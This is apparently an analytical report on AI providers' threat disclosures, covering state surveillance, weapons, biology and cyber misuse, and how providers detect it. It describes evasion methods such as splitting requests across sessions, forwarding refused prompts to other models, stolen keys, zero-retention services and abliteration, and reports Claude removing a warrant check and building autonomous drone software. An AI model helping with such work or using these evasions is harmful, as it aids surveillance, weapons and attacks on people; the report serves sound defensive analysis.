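In Anthropic's clearest surveillance case, a single Claude subscriber in Mali, probably an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako, used the model to do most of the engineering for a system called Lakana 360. Anthropic concluded that the consultant was working with Mali's state intelligence service. The system collects call records, text messages and voice calls from all three national mobile networks, which serve roughly 25 million SIM cards, and can produce an intelligence dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but at the consultant's request, Claude removed the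 warrant check from the part of the system that writes the dossiers.

Anthropic banned the account after the intelligence service had received the system. The ban stopped further engineering help but did not affect the surveillance, because the system runs on local computers with local models. Anthropic did not identify specific victims, but it cited findings by the US State Department and Human Rights Watch that Malian security services have detained and abducted journalists and opposition figures.

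In another operation, a Chinese-speaking operator used Claude to find and approach people in Syria who might inform on Uyghur military units there. The operator knew no Arabic, so Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect, translated replies as they arrived and took the role of an expert to check whether the deception sounded convincing. Claude declined some requests, including one for help with covert interrogation. Anthropic judged that the operation served the Chinese government's aims, but had only low confidence that the operator was a contractor for the state security service.

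OpenAI found what seems to be a far larger effort through one account, which it linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. Later the user asked it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded from the reports that the wider programme, which harassed critics at home and abroad, involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own computers. OpenAI then found online activity consistent with some of the tactics. It might never have learned of the programme if the user had not used ChatGPT for what was mostly clerical work.

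### Weapons and biology

Of the six cases in the September report that concern conventional weapons, three are from China, two from Russia and one from Yemen. The Yemeni group, which had the most ambitious plans, was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 km, and other missile designs. Anthropic reported that the group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in place of software engineers on the rocket's guidance system. The group assigned separate copies of the model to write code, do research and review the results.

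Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the group hid the purpose of others and spread the work across sessions. The group test-fired a rocket and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. It located the group in northern Yemen but didn't name an organisation.

In a Russian case, a small freelance team used Claude to build software for a swarm of explosive drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. Anthropic judged that the team was not a state body, and couldn't verify the team's claims of government funding. The team used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance programming, which shows that most of an actor's activity may reveal little about its misuse.

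Cases involving biology are harder to classify. Anthropic described five in which scientists in countries it doesn't serve bypassed its access controls to work on viruses or toxins that could have both medical and military uses. It did not name the scientists, their institutions or their countries, and it does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. These are therefore not established cases of malicious misuse by the definition used here.

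Anthropic has documented demand for help with dangerous virus research. In May 2026, its filters blocked a grant application for work that would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. The request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists. The platform's developers had arranged for another company's model to answer whatever Claude refused. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. A different researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu, using Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because filters on stronger models block such work. Anthropic estimated that the help was limited and mainly clerical.

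### From faster work to automated attacks

The companies' descriptions of cyber misuse have changed a good deal since February 2024, when OpenAI thought its models gave state hackers only limited, incremental help. By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported on over 40 networks of accounts, but its assessment was much the same. It thought threat actors were adding AI to familiar methods to work faster, not gaining new kinds of attack.

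The following month, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers had moved beyond using AI to be more productive and had begun to deploy malware that uses AI while it runs. That same month, Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it called GTG-1002 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It said AI had carried out 80 to 90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions. According to MSSP Alert, Anthropic also warned that groups with less experience and fewer resources might now be able to mount large attacks of this kind.

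In its next update, in February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group again emphasised that AI was making attackers more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. By May, it was describing a move to industrial-scale use. Digital Watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks* notes that the May findings included Chinese and North Korean groups using AI to look for software flaws. They also included a criminal's code for attacking a previously unknown flaw, and Google believed AI had helped to develop that code.

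The September update detailed an automated attack by a criminal group known as TeamPCP. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* reports that the group used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions for agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in less than six hours. The agents ran from a victim's cloud servers, fixed errors as they arose and changed internet addresses without constant human input. CyberInsider reports that the attack compromised thousands of login details.

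Google reported in September that it had not seen anyone run a fully automated system that found unknown flaws and exploited them against real targets. A Chinese-linked group had tried to build an agent that could study a target and decide what to do next, but had not succeeded.

Mancini (2026), in *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’*, reports Google's claim in November that attackers now have systems that read software updates, work out which flaw an update repairs and build an attack on it without human involvement. This is consistent with the September caution, because a flaw is no longer unknown once the developer has issued a repair. The attackers are trying to reach people before they install the update.

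The slogan also goes further than Google's own classification. Google put the threat at "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several parts of an attack with at least one human operator involved. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat group, said the attacks exploit known weaknesses faster and on a larger scale, rather than relying on groundbreaking methods. OpenAI said something similar in 2025, but at that time a person asked for each piece of help, whereas agents now carry out long sequences of steps themselves.

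### The 832 accounts

Individual cases can't show how common this automation is. The closest to a systematic sample is Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts banned in the year to March 2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). It matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and recorded 13,873 observations.

Most of the accounts were preparing attacks. About 69% used Claude to develop tools, usually malware, and 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one computer to another inside a network after breaking in. Four in five had used Claude Code, so access to an agent did not by itself distinguish the most dangerous users.

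Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding ratings for the threat the actor posed, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They observed more requests for work inside networks, including from people with little or moderate skill, but said better detection may have contributed to the rise.

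The 832 accounts were only some of those that Anthropic investigated and banned, and the researchers chose them because they had enough detail to classify the techniques used. An account used to request one phishing email and then abandoned would be less likely to qualify. The percentages therefore describe well-documented offenders on one company's service, and even the direction of the trend could partly reflect changes in which offenders left a detailed record.

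### Can outsiders trust the reports?

Outside researchers doubted the GTG-1002 report when it appeared, because Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These technical details, such as internet addresses, domain names and file fingerprints, let other defenders search their own records for the same intruder. Without them, nobody else could check whether the campaign had happened as Anthropic described, let alone whether AI had done 80 to 90% of the work.

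In a later account from Anthropic, Guru and colleagues wrote that the hackers ran Claude Code on a computer with Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools, and connected open-source security-testing programs for Claude to operate directly. Claude ran the commands and decided what to do next. The hackers gained access to government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. They used 30 catalogued techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many, but the researchers gave the hackers the maximum risk score because of how they had linked the techniques together.

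This makes the claim more specific, but a list of techniques does little to help a company find out whether these particular hackers broke in. Anthropic did publish usable details for several later cases. For example, it named the malware that GTG-20006 used and listed internet addresses and Telegram groups connected with the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates.

Google's evidence also makes Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 more plausible than it was in November 2025. Google based its September findings partly on break-ins investigated by Mandiant, its incident response company, and not only on what people had typed into Gemini. Mandiant isn't an independent check on Google, but Google has no obvious reason to support a competitor's story. If TeamPCP could automate a mass theft in six hours, a state-sponsored group could probably have automated much of an espionage campaign some months earlier.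 Anthropic is still the only source for the exact percentage.

The companies have something to gain from such reports. A report that hackers used a model to break into governments makes the model look capable, and banning the hackers makes the company look vigilant. Google's November announcement also promoted a security product, Google AI Threat Defense. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* exposed a probably Chinese campaign that blamed AI data centres for higher electricity bills, a complaint that is awkward for OpenAI. The Chinese labs that Anthropic accuses of distillation are its competitors.

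Companies have an incentive to publish some cases, but that isn't evidence that they made them up, and much of the material is unflattering. Anthropic admitted that Claude had complied with one Chinese surveillance operation over many sessions without its safeguards intervening. Anthropic also reported that most of the influence content it found drew little or no genuine response. OpenAI repeatedly said that it couldn't verify what scammers claimed to have earned. A company interested only in looking powerful and vigilant would have left out these details. Selection is a more serious problem than fabrication, because the published cases could mislead as a group even if each one were accurate.

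News coverage does little to verify the companies' claims. For example, CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* relays Anthropic's account of its cases without independently confirming them. People with their own evidence do support the companies' accounts of some cases.

| Case | Outside evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Microsoft published a report in July 2026 on the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that the group used to reach travellers | The method of theft and malware delivery |
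| Fake lawyers offering to recover lost money | The FBI and an impersonated law firm issued warnings | The scam |
| Radio station in the Central African Republic | The investigative project All Eyes on Wagner tipped off Anthropic | The station's Wagner funding and the identities of those involved |
| "No Bell" | Meta gave OpenAI the first lead and banned the Facebook pages | The fake news outlets |
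| Distillation by Chinese labs | Three US security agencies made the same general accusation | The practice, though not each of Anthropic's figures |

Reporters have occasionally found further support for the companies' findings. In August 2026, OpenAI banned Russian accounts that had promoted a think tank. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that researchers the think tank had listed as affiliates said they had no affiliation with it.

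Except in distillation cases, the outside evidence is mostly about the operation, not the model's part in it. Microsoft can study malware on a hotel guest's laptop, and the FBI can interview someone who paid a fake lawyer, but only the provider has the prompts. Outsiders can therefore be fairly sure that many of these operations took place, though they have to rely on the provider's account of what the AI contributed.

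### Amount and uplift

Together, the reports leave no reasonable doubt that malicious misuse happens and is varied. Three competing companies have each found it, in dozens of operations, and the culprits range from intelligence services to romance scammers. The conclusion would hold even if half the cases contained serious errors.

The published cases can't be used to estimate how much misuse there is. Anthropic wrote that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it had picked the most notable and novel. Treating them as a representative sample would be badly misleading. AI directly executed or orchestrated the majority of the cyber operations in that report, yet only 6.5% of the 832 banned accounts had used Claude to move through a network. Most of the September cases came from a later period, so part of the gap may be real change. But a threat report is also much more likely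 to include an automated break-in than a request to tidy up malware.

The companies' totals also can't be added up, because OpenAI counts networks while the Anthropic study counted accounts, and one network can contain hundreds of accounts. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 separate biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This figure is easier to interpret because Anthropic stated the period and population it searched and included the harmless results. Neither company has published anything similar for fraud or hacking.

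The reports are even weaker as evidence of uplift. Anthropic says that the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, but it gives no comparable time for the same criminals working unaided. ShinyHunters had also carried out large thefts before. GTG-20006, if it was Midnight Blizzard, had already become a capable espionage group without Claude.

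The case for uplift is stronger when an operator clearly lacked a skill or the staff that the job required. The person trying to recruit informants in Syria spoke no Arabic, and the consultant in Mali did work that would normally take a team of engineers. But the sponsors might have hired a translator or more programmers instead, so the model may only have saved them money and time. Anthropic's risk scores don't settle this, because the part that covers the model's contribution is the company's own assessment of what users asked for and got, not a measurement of extra damage.

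## How do hosting companies detect misuse, and what do they miss?

Before a provider can report misuse, it has to find the account among millions and work out what its user is doing. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company gets leads from automated tools, its enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. Investigators then review the activity, identify who is responsible when the evidence allows, and ban the accounts.

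### From a flag to a ban

Monitoring usually starts with a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as harmless and probably harmful. It needs only the text of a request or an answer, so it can work in real time and block an answer before the user gets it. Guru and colleagues report that classifiers on Anthropic's most capable models now automatically block work on ransomware and mass data theft. But a classifier that processes one request at a time can't identify the user, and it can infer the user's purpose only from the text of that request.

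Account records can raise suspicion even if nobody reads a conversation. They show when someone opened the account, what email address and payment details they gave, where they log in from and how heavily they use the model. Anthropic investigated one account opened with a randomly generated email address shortly before it was used. The logins came through the same proxies (computers that relay traffic and hide its origin) as those of a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned. The account turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen customers.

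Anthropic can ask for proof of identity when an account shows signs of resale or of use from a country the company doesn't serve, and it can ban users who don't provide that proof. These signals can link two accounts, but they don't show what the owners are doing, and many honest people also hide their location.

Classifiers mostly look for kinds of misuse that their makers thought of in advance. Anthropic built a tool called Clio partly to find the others, and Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it works:

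1. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user asked for.
2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. A standard method called k-means clustering sorts the conversations into groups with similar embeddings.
4. A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and description for it.
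5. Clio arranges the groups into broader categories that analysts can browse.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with the 5% expected from random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a provider can afford to search a large sample.

When Anthropic uses Clio for general research, it discards groups of conversations that come from only a few accounts, and a model removes any description that contains private information. For safety work, Anthropic switches off both protections and lets a few authorised staff trace a group back to its accounts. One such search turned up many accounts asking for search engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them.

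Clio needs many similar conversations to form a group, so it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that it can't prove that a kind of behaviour is absent.

Some leads come from people who have seen another part of the operation. Anthropic found the Kenyan political posts after OpenAI told it about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform. A tip can identify a user whose requests would never have attracted attention, but the provider still needs records of those requests to investigate.

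Human investigators connect these pieces of evidence. After a classifier blocked the chikungunya grant application, Anthropic's staff noticed that supposedly civilian researchers planned to do the work at a military institute. That prompted a wider investigation, which uncovered the platform behind the request, the resellers its developers used and how it kept conversations out of Anthropic's records. Investigators need readable conversations, account records and often public sources, and their work takes far longer than running a classifier.

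Providers often rely on what users reveal about themselves to work out who is behind an account. A group of Iranian propagandists hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly named their institutions and jobs in conversations with Claude. A provider can ban people without knowing who they are, as Anthropic did in the Kenyan case, but knowing who is responsible helps it find the rest of their accounts. Anthropic tries to trace the accounts on a proxy network to one organisation so that it can ban them together.

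### Why human investigation is the bottleneck

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its classifier catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It therefore flags 900 malicious accounts and about 50,000 innocent ones. Fewer than 2% of the flagged accounts are malicious, even though the classifier classifies more than 99% of all accounts correctly.

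Malicious accounts are so rare that even a small error rate among innocent users produces far more false alarms than real cases, which statisticians call the base-rate problem. A company that banned everyone it flagged would ban more than 50 innocent customers for every malicious one, so someone has to review the flagged accounts. At ten minutes each, that would take about 8,500 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person. Ten minutes might be enough to dismiss a false alarm, but not to investigate a network of thousands of fake dating profiles.

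The provider can shorten the list by flagging only the clearest cases, or by also requiring a second warning sign, such as suspicious payment details, but either way it will miss more malicious accounts. The table extends the example with invented figures, calculated on the assumption that suspicious payment details are unrelated to the classifier's mistakes.

| Rule for sending an account to an investigator | Malicious accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right | Malicious accounts missed |
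|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier described above | 900 | About 50,000 | 1.8% | 100 |
| A stricter classifier that catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.01% | 600 | About 1,000 | 38% | 400 |
| The original classifier plus suspicious payment details, found on half of malicious accounts and 1% of innocent ones | 450 | About 500 | 47% | 550 |

A provider with few investigators may reasonably choose a detection rule that misses half of the malicious accounts, because a broader rule would flag more accounts than its staff could review. The number of cases it finds therefore depends partly on how many investigators it employs.

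The effect of a 0.5% error rate also depends on whether it applies to accounts or conversations. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.5% of conversations, someone who had 100 innocent conversations would have about a 39% chance of being flagged at least once, assuming the errors were independent.

Anthropic has published some evidence of the mistakes real classifiers make. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared its ratings with the classifiers' flags across groups of conversations. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But the classifiers often flagged requests for help with job applications, perhaps because CVs contain so much personal information. They also flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters and harmless programming questions related to security.

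The classifiers also erred in the opposite direction, flagging only 31% of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes and often missing translations of sexually explicit text. These were 2024 classifiers, and the researchers treated the model's ratings as correct, so the results are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes classifiers make than of how often they make them now.

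### What monitoring misses

Some harmful projects consist largely of requests that look innocent one at a time. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau had Claude find suppliers, draft requests for quotes and write tender documents. The manager was trying to get around European export controls, but Anthropic noted that each request seemed mundane. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the developer broke the project into smaller tasks.

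Looking at an account's whole history helps with this, but as Guru and colleagues found, the most dangerous users often look ordinary there too.

The history may also be spread over several companies. OpenAI pointed out in February 2026 that threat actors may use different models at different stages of their work. The dating-app studio, for example, made its profile pictures with another company's model. A company that saw only the pictures would have had little reason to suspect fraud. Companies can reconstruct such an operation by sharing what they know, unless part of the work is done on the user's own machine.

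When an attacker uses a stolen account or API key, the provider sees activity that looks like an established customer's. Anthropic adds that the owner pays for the computing and that the thief can resell the key. A hacktivist who attacked European political organisations mixed malicious requests with the key owners' normal traffic. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates switched to their victims' keys after breaking in. A criminal group that had attacked hotel booking sites stole keys from an AI company, then attacked about 30 others in roughly four days.

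Resellers mix many people's requests in one account. The reseller that Anthropic traced through its proxies had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days, on behalf of unrelated customers. In about an hour, one customer used Claude to write an entire grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. A provider that looks at the account's overall behaviour sees all the customers' activity mixed together, and banning the account doesn't reveal who they were.

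A hosting company can also see misuse by people who never chose its model, when an intermediary forwards their requests to it. Anthropic reports that the Chinese labs DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot sent Claude almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The DeepSeek customers whose work Anthropic saw this way included engineers building a case management system for a Chinese police bureau.

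Some requests are legitimate or malicious depending on who makes them. A criminal may ask for the same scan of a company's network as a security tester who has the company's permission. Anthropic addresses this with a verification programme that lets people who defend computer systems keep using its models for riskier work.

Even a good record as a security researcher doesn't prove honest intentions. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted.

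The problem is at least as difficult in biology. Anthropic's classifiers let through most of the venom and toxin work described in its September report, which the company says was by design. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't both permit the medical uses and prevent the harmful ones, and that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted.

### How long operations run

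Unusually, Anthropic's September report gives some idea of how long people misused a model before the company stopped them. It rarely gives both a start date and a ban date, but all of the operations in it ended between December 2025 and August 2026, so we can put rough limits on how long the misuse lasted.

| Operation | How long it ran | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Further attacks by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates using one stolen key | About three weeks | Stated by Anthropic |
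| Hacktivist campaign against European political organisations | A month | Stated by Anthropic |
| Pro-Russian articles by a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova | At least nine weeks | Began before Moldova's election on 28 September 2025 and ended in December or later |
| Russian team developing a drone swarm | At most three and a half months | Began in mid-May 2026 and ended by August |

The two stolen-key cases are the clearest examples. The providers took three or four weeks to notice, which is a long time when attackers work this fast. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attackers stole a software company's data in bulk within hours of first gaining access to its systems. A provider that takes weeks to notice a stolen key may prevent later attacks, but many of the earlier victims will already have lost their data.

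We can't work out a typical detection delay from these figures, because the cases aren't a representative sample and don't include operations that nobody has found. If long-running operations survive because they are harder to detect, the published durations are too short on average. But the durations could also overstate the delay before detection, because investigators may watch an operation for a while to find all of its accounts before banning anyone.

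### Seeing a misuser and stopping one

*Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes covert tests of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. The tests triggered safeguards on all four platforms, but each platform still produced information that could have helped someone plan and carry out an attack.

When a safeguard goes off, the provider has a reason to look at the account, even if the safeguard fails to prevent the harmful answer. The provider could still identify the user and warn potential victims, but only if it investigates the flag, which in the base-rate example would be one of more than 50,000. GAO's tests are good evidence that a determined user could get past the safeguards in spring 2026. But at one per platform, the tests are too few to show how often real misusers trigger a safeguard, or how often anyone investigates when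 they do.

A provider can also block every request it recognises as harmful without stopping the person making the requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked all the exchanges connected with the chikungunya application, but the research continued, and Claude later helped edit its results. The platform's operator was using consumer subscriptions under new identities within weeks of the ban. The person behind a fake news operation in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts.

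The largest distillation campaign, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, was highly visible. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, with nearly 3 million a day at the peak. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

The number of bans is a poor measure of how many people a provider has stopped, because one persistent operator can account for dozens or thousands of them. Each ban still makes misuse harder and may give investigators new leads.

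### Privacy and data retention

A provider can connect requests made on different days only if it keeps some record of them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives espionage and extortion campaigns as examples of misuse that may only become apparent across many requests. But the same records contain customers' medical questions, business plans and unpublished code. Most flags are wrong, so investigators who follow them up will mostly look at the records of innocent people.

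Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing them. Classifiers can still check a request as it arrives, but according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company's existing checks for these customers judge each interaction separately. Such checks are poorly suited to finding misuse that someone has split into innocent-looking pieces.

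Both companies changed their rules in 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers from its Fable and Mythos models for 30 days, including those of business customers who previously had zero retention. It already kept conversations from its consumer plans. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that the company began to back away from the requirement in September, after businesses objected. Anthropic's *Covered Models* page still lists 30 days as the default but offers some customers a temporary exemption. The table summarizes the two companies' main arrangements, based on that page and OpenAI's current API rules.

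| Arrangement | What happens to prompts and answers | What monitoring remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API by default | OpenAI may keep them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or safety requires it | Comparing requests over time |
| OpenAI, zero retention | OpenAI doesn't keep them, except for images that may show child sexual abuse | Automated checks of each interaction separately |
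| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | They stay in storage that the customer controls | Automated checks across interactions, without OpenAI's staff seeing the content |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention, for particular customers where there is a severe risk | OpenAI may keep whatever its classifiers flag | Human review of flagged content |
| Anthropic, Fable and Mythos by default | Anthropic keeps them for at least 30 days | Automated checks across requests, and human review of flagged content |
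| Anthropic, temporary exemption for eligible Fable customers | Anthropic doesn't keep them | Real-time classifiers |

In August 2026, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, which is meant to detect misuse while preserving customers' privacy. Software looks for patterns across a customer's interactions and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of any problem it finds. Anthropic is introducing a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which can keep the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls.

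These systems should make it easier to detect misuse spread over many requests, but they don't provide the text that investigators normally use to tell a criminal from a security tester. OpenAI says that customers can investigate alerts themselves and choose to share relevant information. That should work if an honest company has a dishonest employee or a thief is using its key. But a customer that is misusing the model itself has an incentive not to share anything. OpenAI therefore depends more on vetting customers beforehand, and it requires them to apply for approval to get zero retention.

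Keeping only summaries would reduce how much private text staff see, but the summaries could still leak private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone could extract it from the kind of summaries that Clio produces.

Thirty days of records may also be too few to reconstruct a long operation. If someone had misused a model for ten weeks before a classifier first flagged them, nearly six weeks of unflagged conversations would already be gone.

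Anthropic's 30-day retention rule covers only its Fable and Mythos models, but nearly all of the misuse in its September report involved older or less capable models, which eligible customers can still use with zero retention. The virology platform had used a zero-retention service to hide its conversations. After Anthropic banned every account it could connect to the platform, the platform's customers kept reaching Claude through partners that also had zero-retention arrangements.

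## What can be seen when the model runs on the user's own machine?

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer has no requests to inspect and no account to ban. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* compares released weights to ordinary software, which people can copy, modify and build into systems that the original developer will never observe. The original safeguards are also weak. University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and were able to defeat the safeguards of every one.

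Outsiders have to rely on traces that users leave elsewhere.

| Trace | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Download counts | How often people obtained a model | Who they were and what they did with it |
| Modified models published online | That someone removed the safeguards | Private modifications |
| Servers left open to the internet | Which models they run, and sometimes the standing instructions | Every server that its owner secured |
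| Malware recovered from victims | Any prompts inside it, and the service it contacted | Models that only helped to write it |
| Seized computers and leaked databases | What particular people asked for | Everyone whom police didn't arrest and hackers didn't expose |

A hosted model's records occasionally reveal that someone is also using a local model. This happened with the Chinese harassment programme and Mali's surveillance system, but only because somebody involved also used ChatGPT or Claude.

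### Counting uncensored models

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, tried to count the uncensored models on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing open models. (Lin also led the 2024 study of malicious applications.) The site had over 700,000 models by June 2024, far too many to install and test. But most models descend from other models, and their descriptions often list their parents and training data. One model, ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, has a description that doesn't mention safeguards but names a training dataset full of harmful content. The researchers used such relationships to infer which models were uncensored:

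1. They collected 17,104 models and 1,309 associated datasets, with data up to July 2025. Searches for 15 terms such as "uncensored" and "NSFW" (not safe for work) produced 15,732 of the models. Most of the others came from searches for the names of popular models.
2. They built a graph in which every model and dataset was a point, and arrows connected each one to whatever people had made from it.
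3. They labelled 1,218 models as uncensored, 1,218 as censored, and 171 datasets as one or the other, based on their descriptions.
4. They trained a graph attention network, a program that classifies each point using information about its neighbours as well as its own description.

For each point v, the network calculates h′ᵥ = Σ αᵥᵤ W hᵤ, where hᵤ is a list of numbers representing the description of a neighbour u, W is a set of learned weights, and αᵥᵤ is the attention weight given to that neighbour. A second small network then turns h′ᵥ into a probability that the model is uncensored.

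The method classified 11,598 of the 17,104 models as uncensored. When the researchers tested it on held-back labelled models, about 99% of those it called uncensored had that label. A simple keyword search was 74% accurate. However, the labels came from descriptions, so this test mostly measured how well the network could predict what a description would claim. One of its mistakes was to classify Meta's Llama-3.2-1B as uncensored. That model has had safety training, but its description warns about unpredictable output.

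The researchers therefore ran some of the models, giving 55 harmful prompts to 84 classified as uncensored and 22 classified as censored. They concluded that all 84 really were uncensored. The uncensored models answered an average of 69% of the prompts without using a known refusal phrase, compared with 23% for the censored models. For prompts about malware, the figures were 89% and 30%.

The researchers chose 12 models for each of four ways of making an uncensored model, then added the models that these came from. Finding no errors in a simple random sample of 84 would suggest that fewer than about 3.5% of the 11,598 were misclassified, but that estimate doesn't apply to a sample chosen this way. The difference between 69% and 23% is still large enough to show that the category is meaningful, though it is a difference of degree, since the average "uncensored" model refused almost a third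 of the prompts.

The total also overstates the variety of models. About 75% of the 11,598 are compressed copies, which store a model's weights less precisely so that it can run on cheaper hardware. Excluding them leaves roughly 2,950 models. Developers made 548 models by "abliteration", which finds and removes the internal pattern associated with refusing a request.

### What the downloads and applications show

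Lin and colleagues describe widespread abuse of these models and cite download counts as evidence of their scale. The 11,598 models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. Ten models account for nearly half of those downloads, and none of the ten has "uncensored" in its name.

Mistral-7B-v0.1 is the most downloaded of the ten models, with over 19 million downloads. It is a general-purpose base model that developers use as a starting point for their own systems. It counts as uncensored because Mistral released it without moderation, not because anyone modified it for crime. Another of the ten, gpt-neo-125m, is about the size of the smallest GPT-2.

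Download counts therefore measure availability. The count for Mistral's model would be the same whether criminals accounted for none of the downloads or 10,000 of them. Counts also include repeat downloads by the same company and omit copies passed between friends. Lin and colleagues found a third of the uncensored models on five other websites as well, and Hugging Face's figures don't include downloads from those sites.

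Judging by their descriptions, 3,446 models are intended for NSFW role-play and 413, less than 4% of the models, for offensive cybersecurity. The researchers classed erotic role-play and storytelling as malicious, but most erotic fiction for adults isn't intended to harm anyone, so it isn't malicious misuse as this report defines it.

They also looked for applications that used the models.

| Where they searched | Starting point | Found to involve uncensored models | Main purposes |
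|---|---|---|---|
| AI directories | 853 web applications | 52 | 37 offered NSFW role-play, and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code |
| GitHub | 1,045 code repositories | 229 | Mostly harmless; 14 were for NSFW role-play or storytelling |
| Three crime forums | 16,106 listings | 32 | 20 promoted applications such as WormGPT, and 12 gave advice on running a model |

Of the 229 GitHub projects, 215 had no malicious purpose even by the researchers' broad definition, which is a reason not to assume that "uncensored" means "criminal". But GitHub is public, and people building crime tools have good reason to keep them off it.

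The 12 forum listings with advice are worrying despite their small number. In one, a user shared a script for a program called DarkGPT and explained how to run it with free uncensored models instead of paying for a criminal service. Anyone who followed the instructions successfully would no longer need to buy anything or ask for help, so they could disappear from the forums. The study provides good evidence that criminals can easily get uncensored models and that some have tried to, but it doesn't connect the models to particular attacks.

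### Malware that queries a model

If a criminal uses a local model to write malware and then deploys the finished program, victims never receive the model or the prompts. A few malicious programs query a model while they run. These are easier to recognise because they have to contain their prompts or some way of getting them.

In June 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group found that APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, was attacking Ukraine with malware that queries a language model. Google had not seen malware do this in a live operation before. Google calls the program PROMPTSTEAL, and Ukraine's computer emergency response team calls it LAMEHUG. The program is disguised as an image generator. While the victim uses it, it prompts the model to write Windows commands that collect information about the computer and copy documents into a folder. It runs the commands without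 checking them and sends the results to the attackers.

APT28's program PROMPTSTEAL used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from China's Alibaba, but APT28 didn't run the model on its own computers. The program sent its requests to Hugging Face, probably using stolen access keys, so Hugging Face could have seen the requests. PROMPTSTEAL therefore shows that state hackers use open-weight models, but it isn't an example of self-hosting.

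HONESTCUE, which Google first observed in September 2025, prompted Gemini for C# code that would download and run a file, then compiled that code in memory without saving it to the victim's disk. Google Threat Intelligence Group noted that the prompts were unlikely to seem malicious by themselves, since many harmless programs also download and run files. One user had uploaded many slightly different samples to VirusTotal, possibly to see whether antivirus programs recognised them. Google concluded that one person or a small group was probably still testing the idea.

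| Program | Model | How it reaches the model | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
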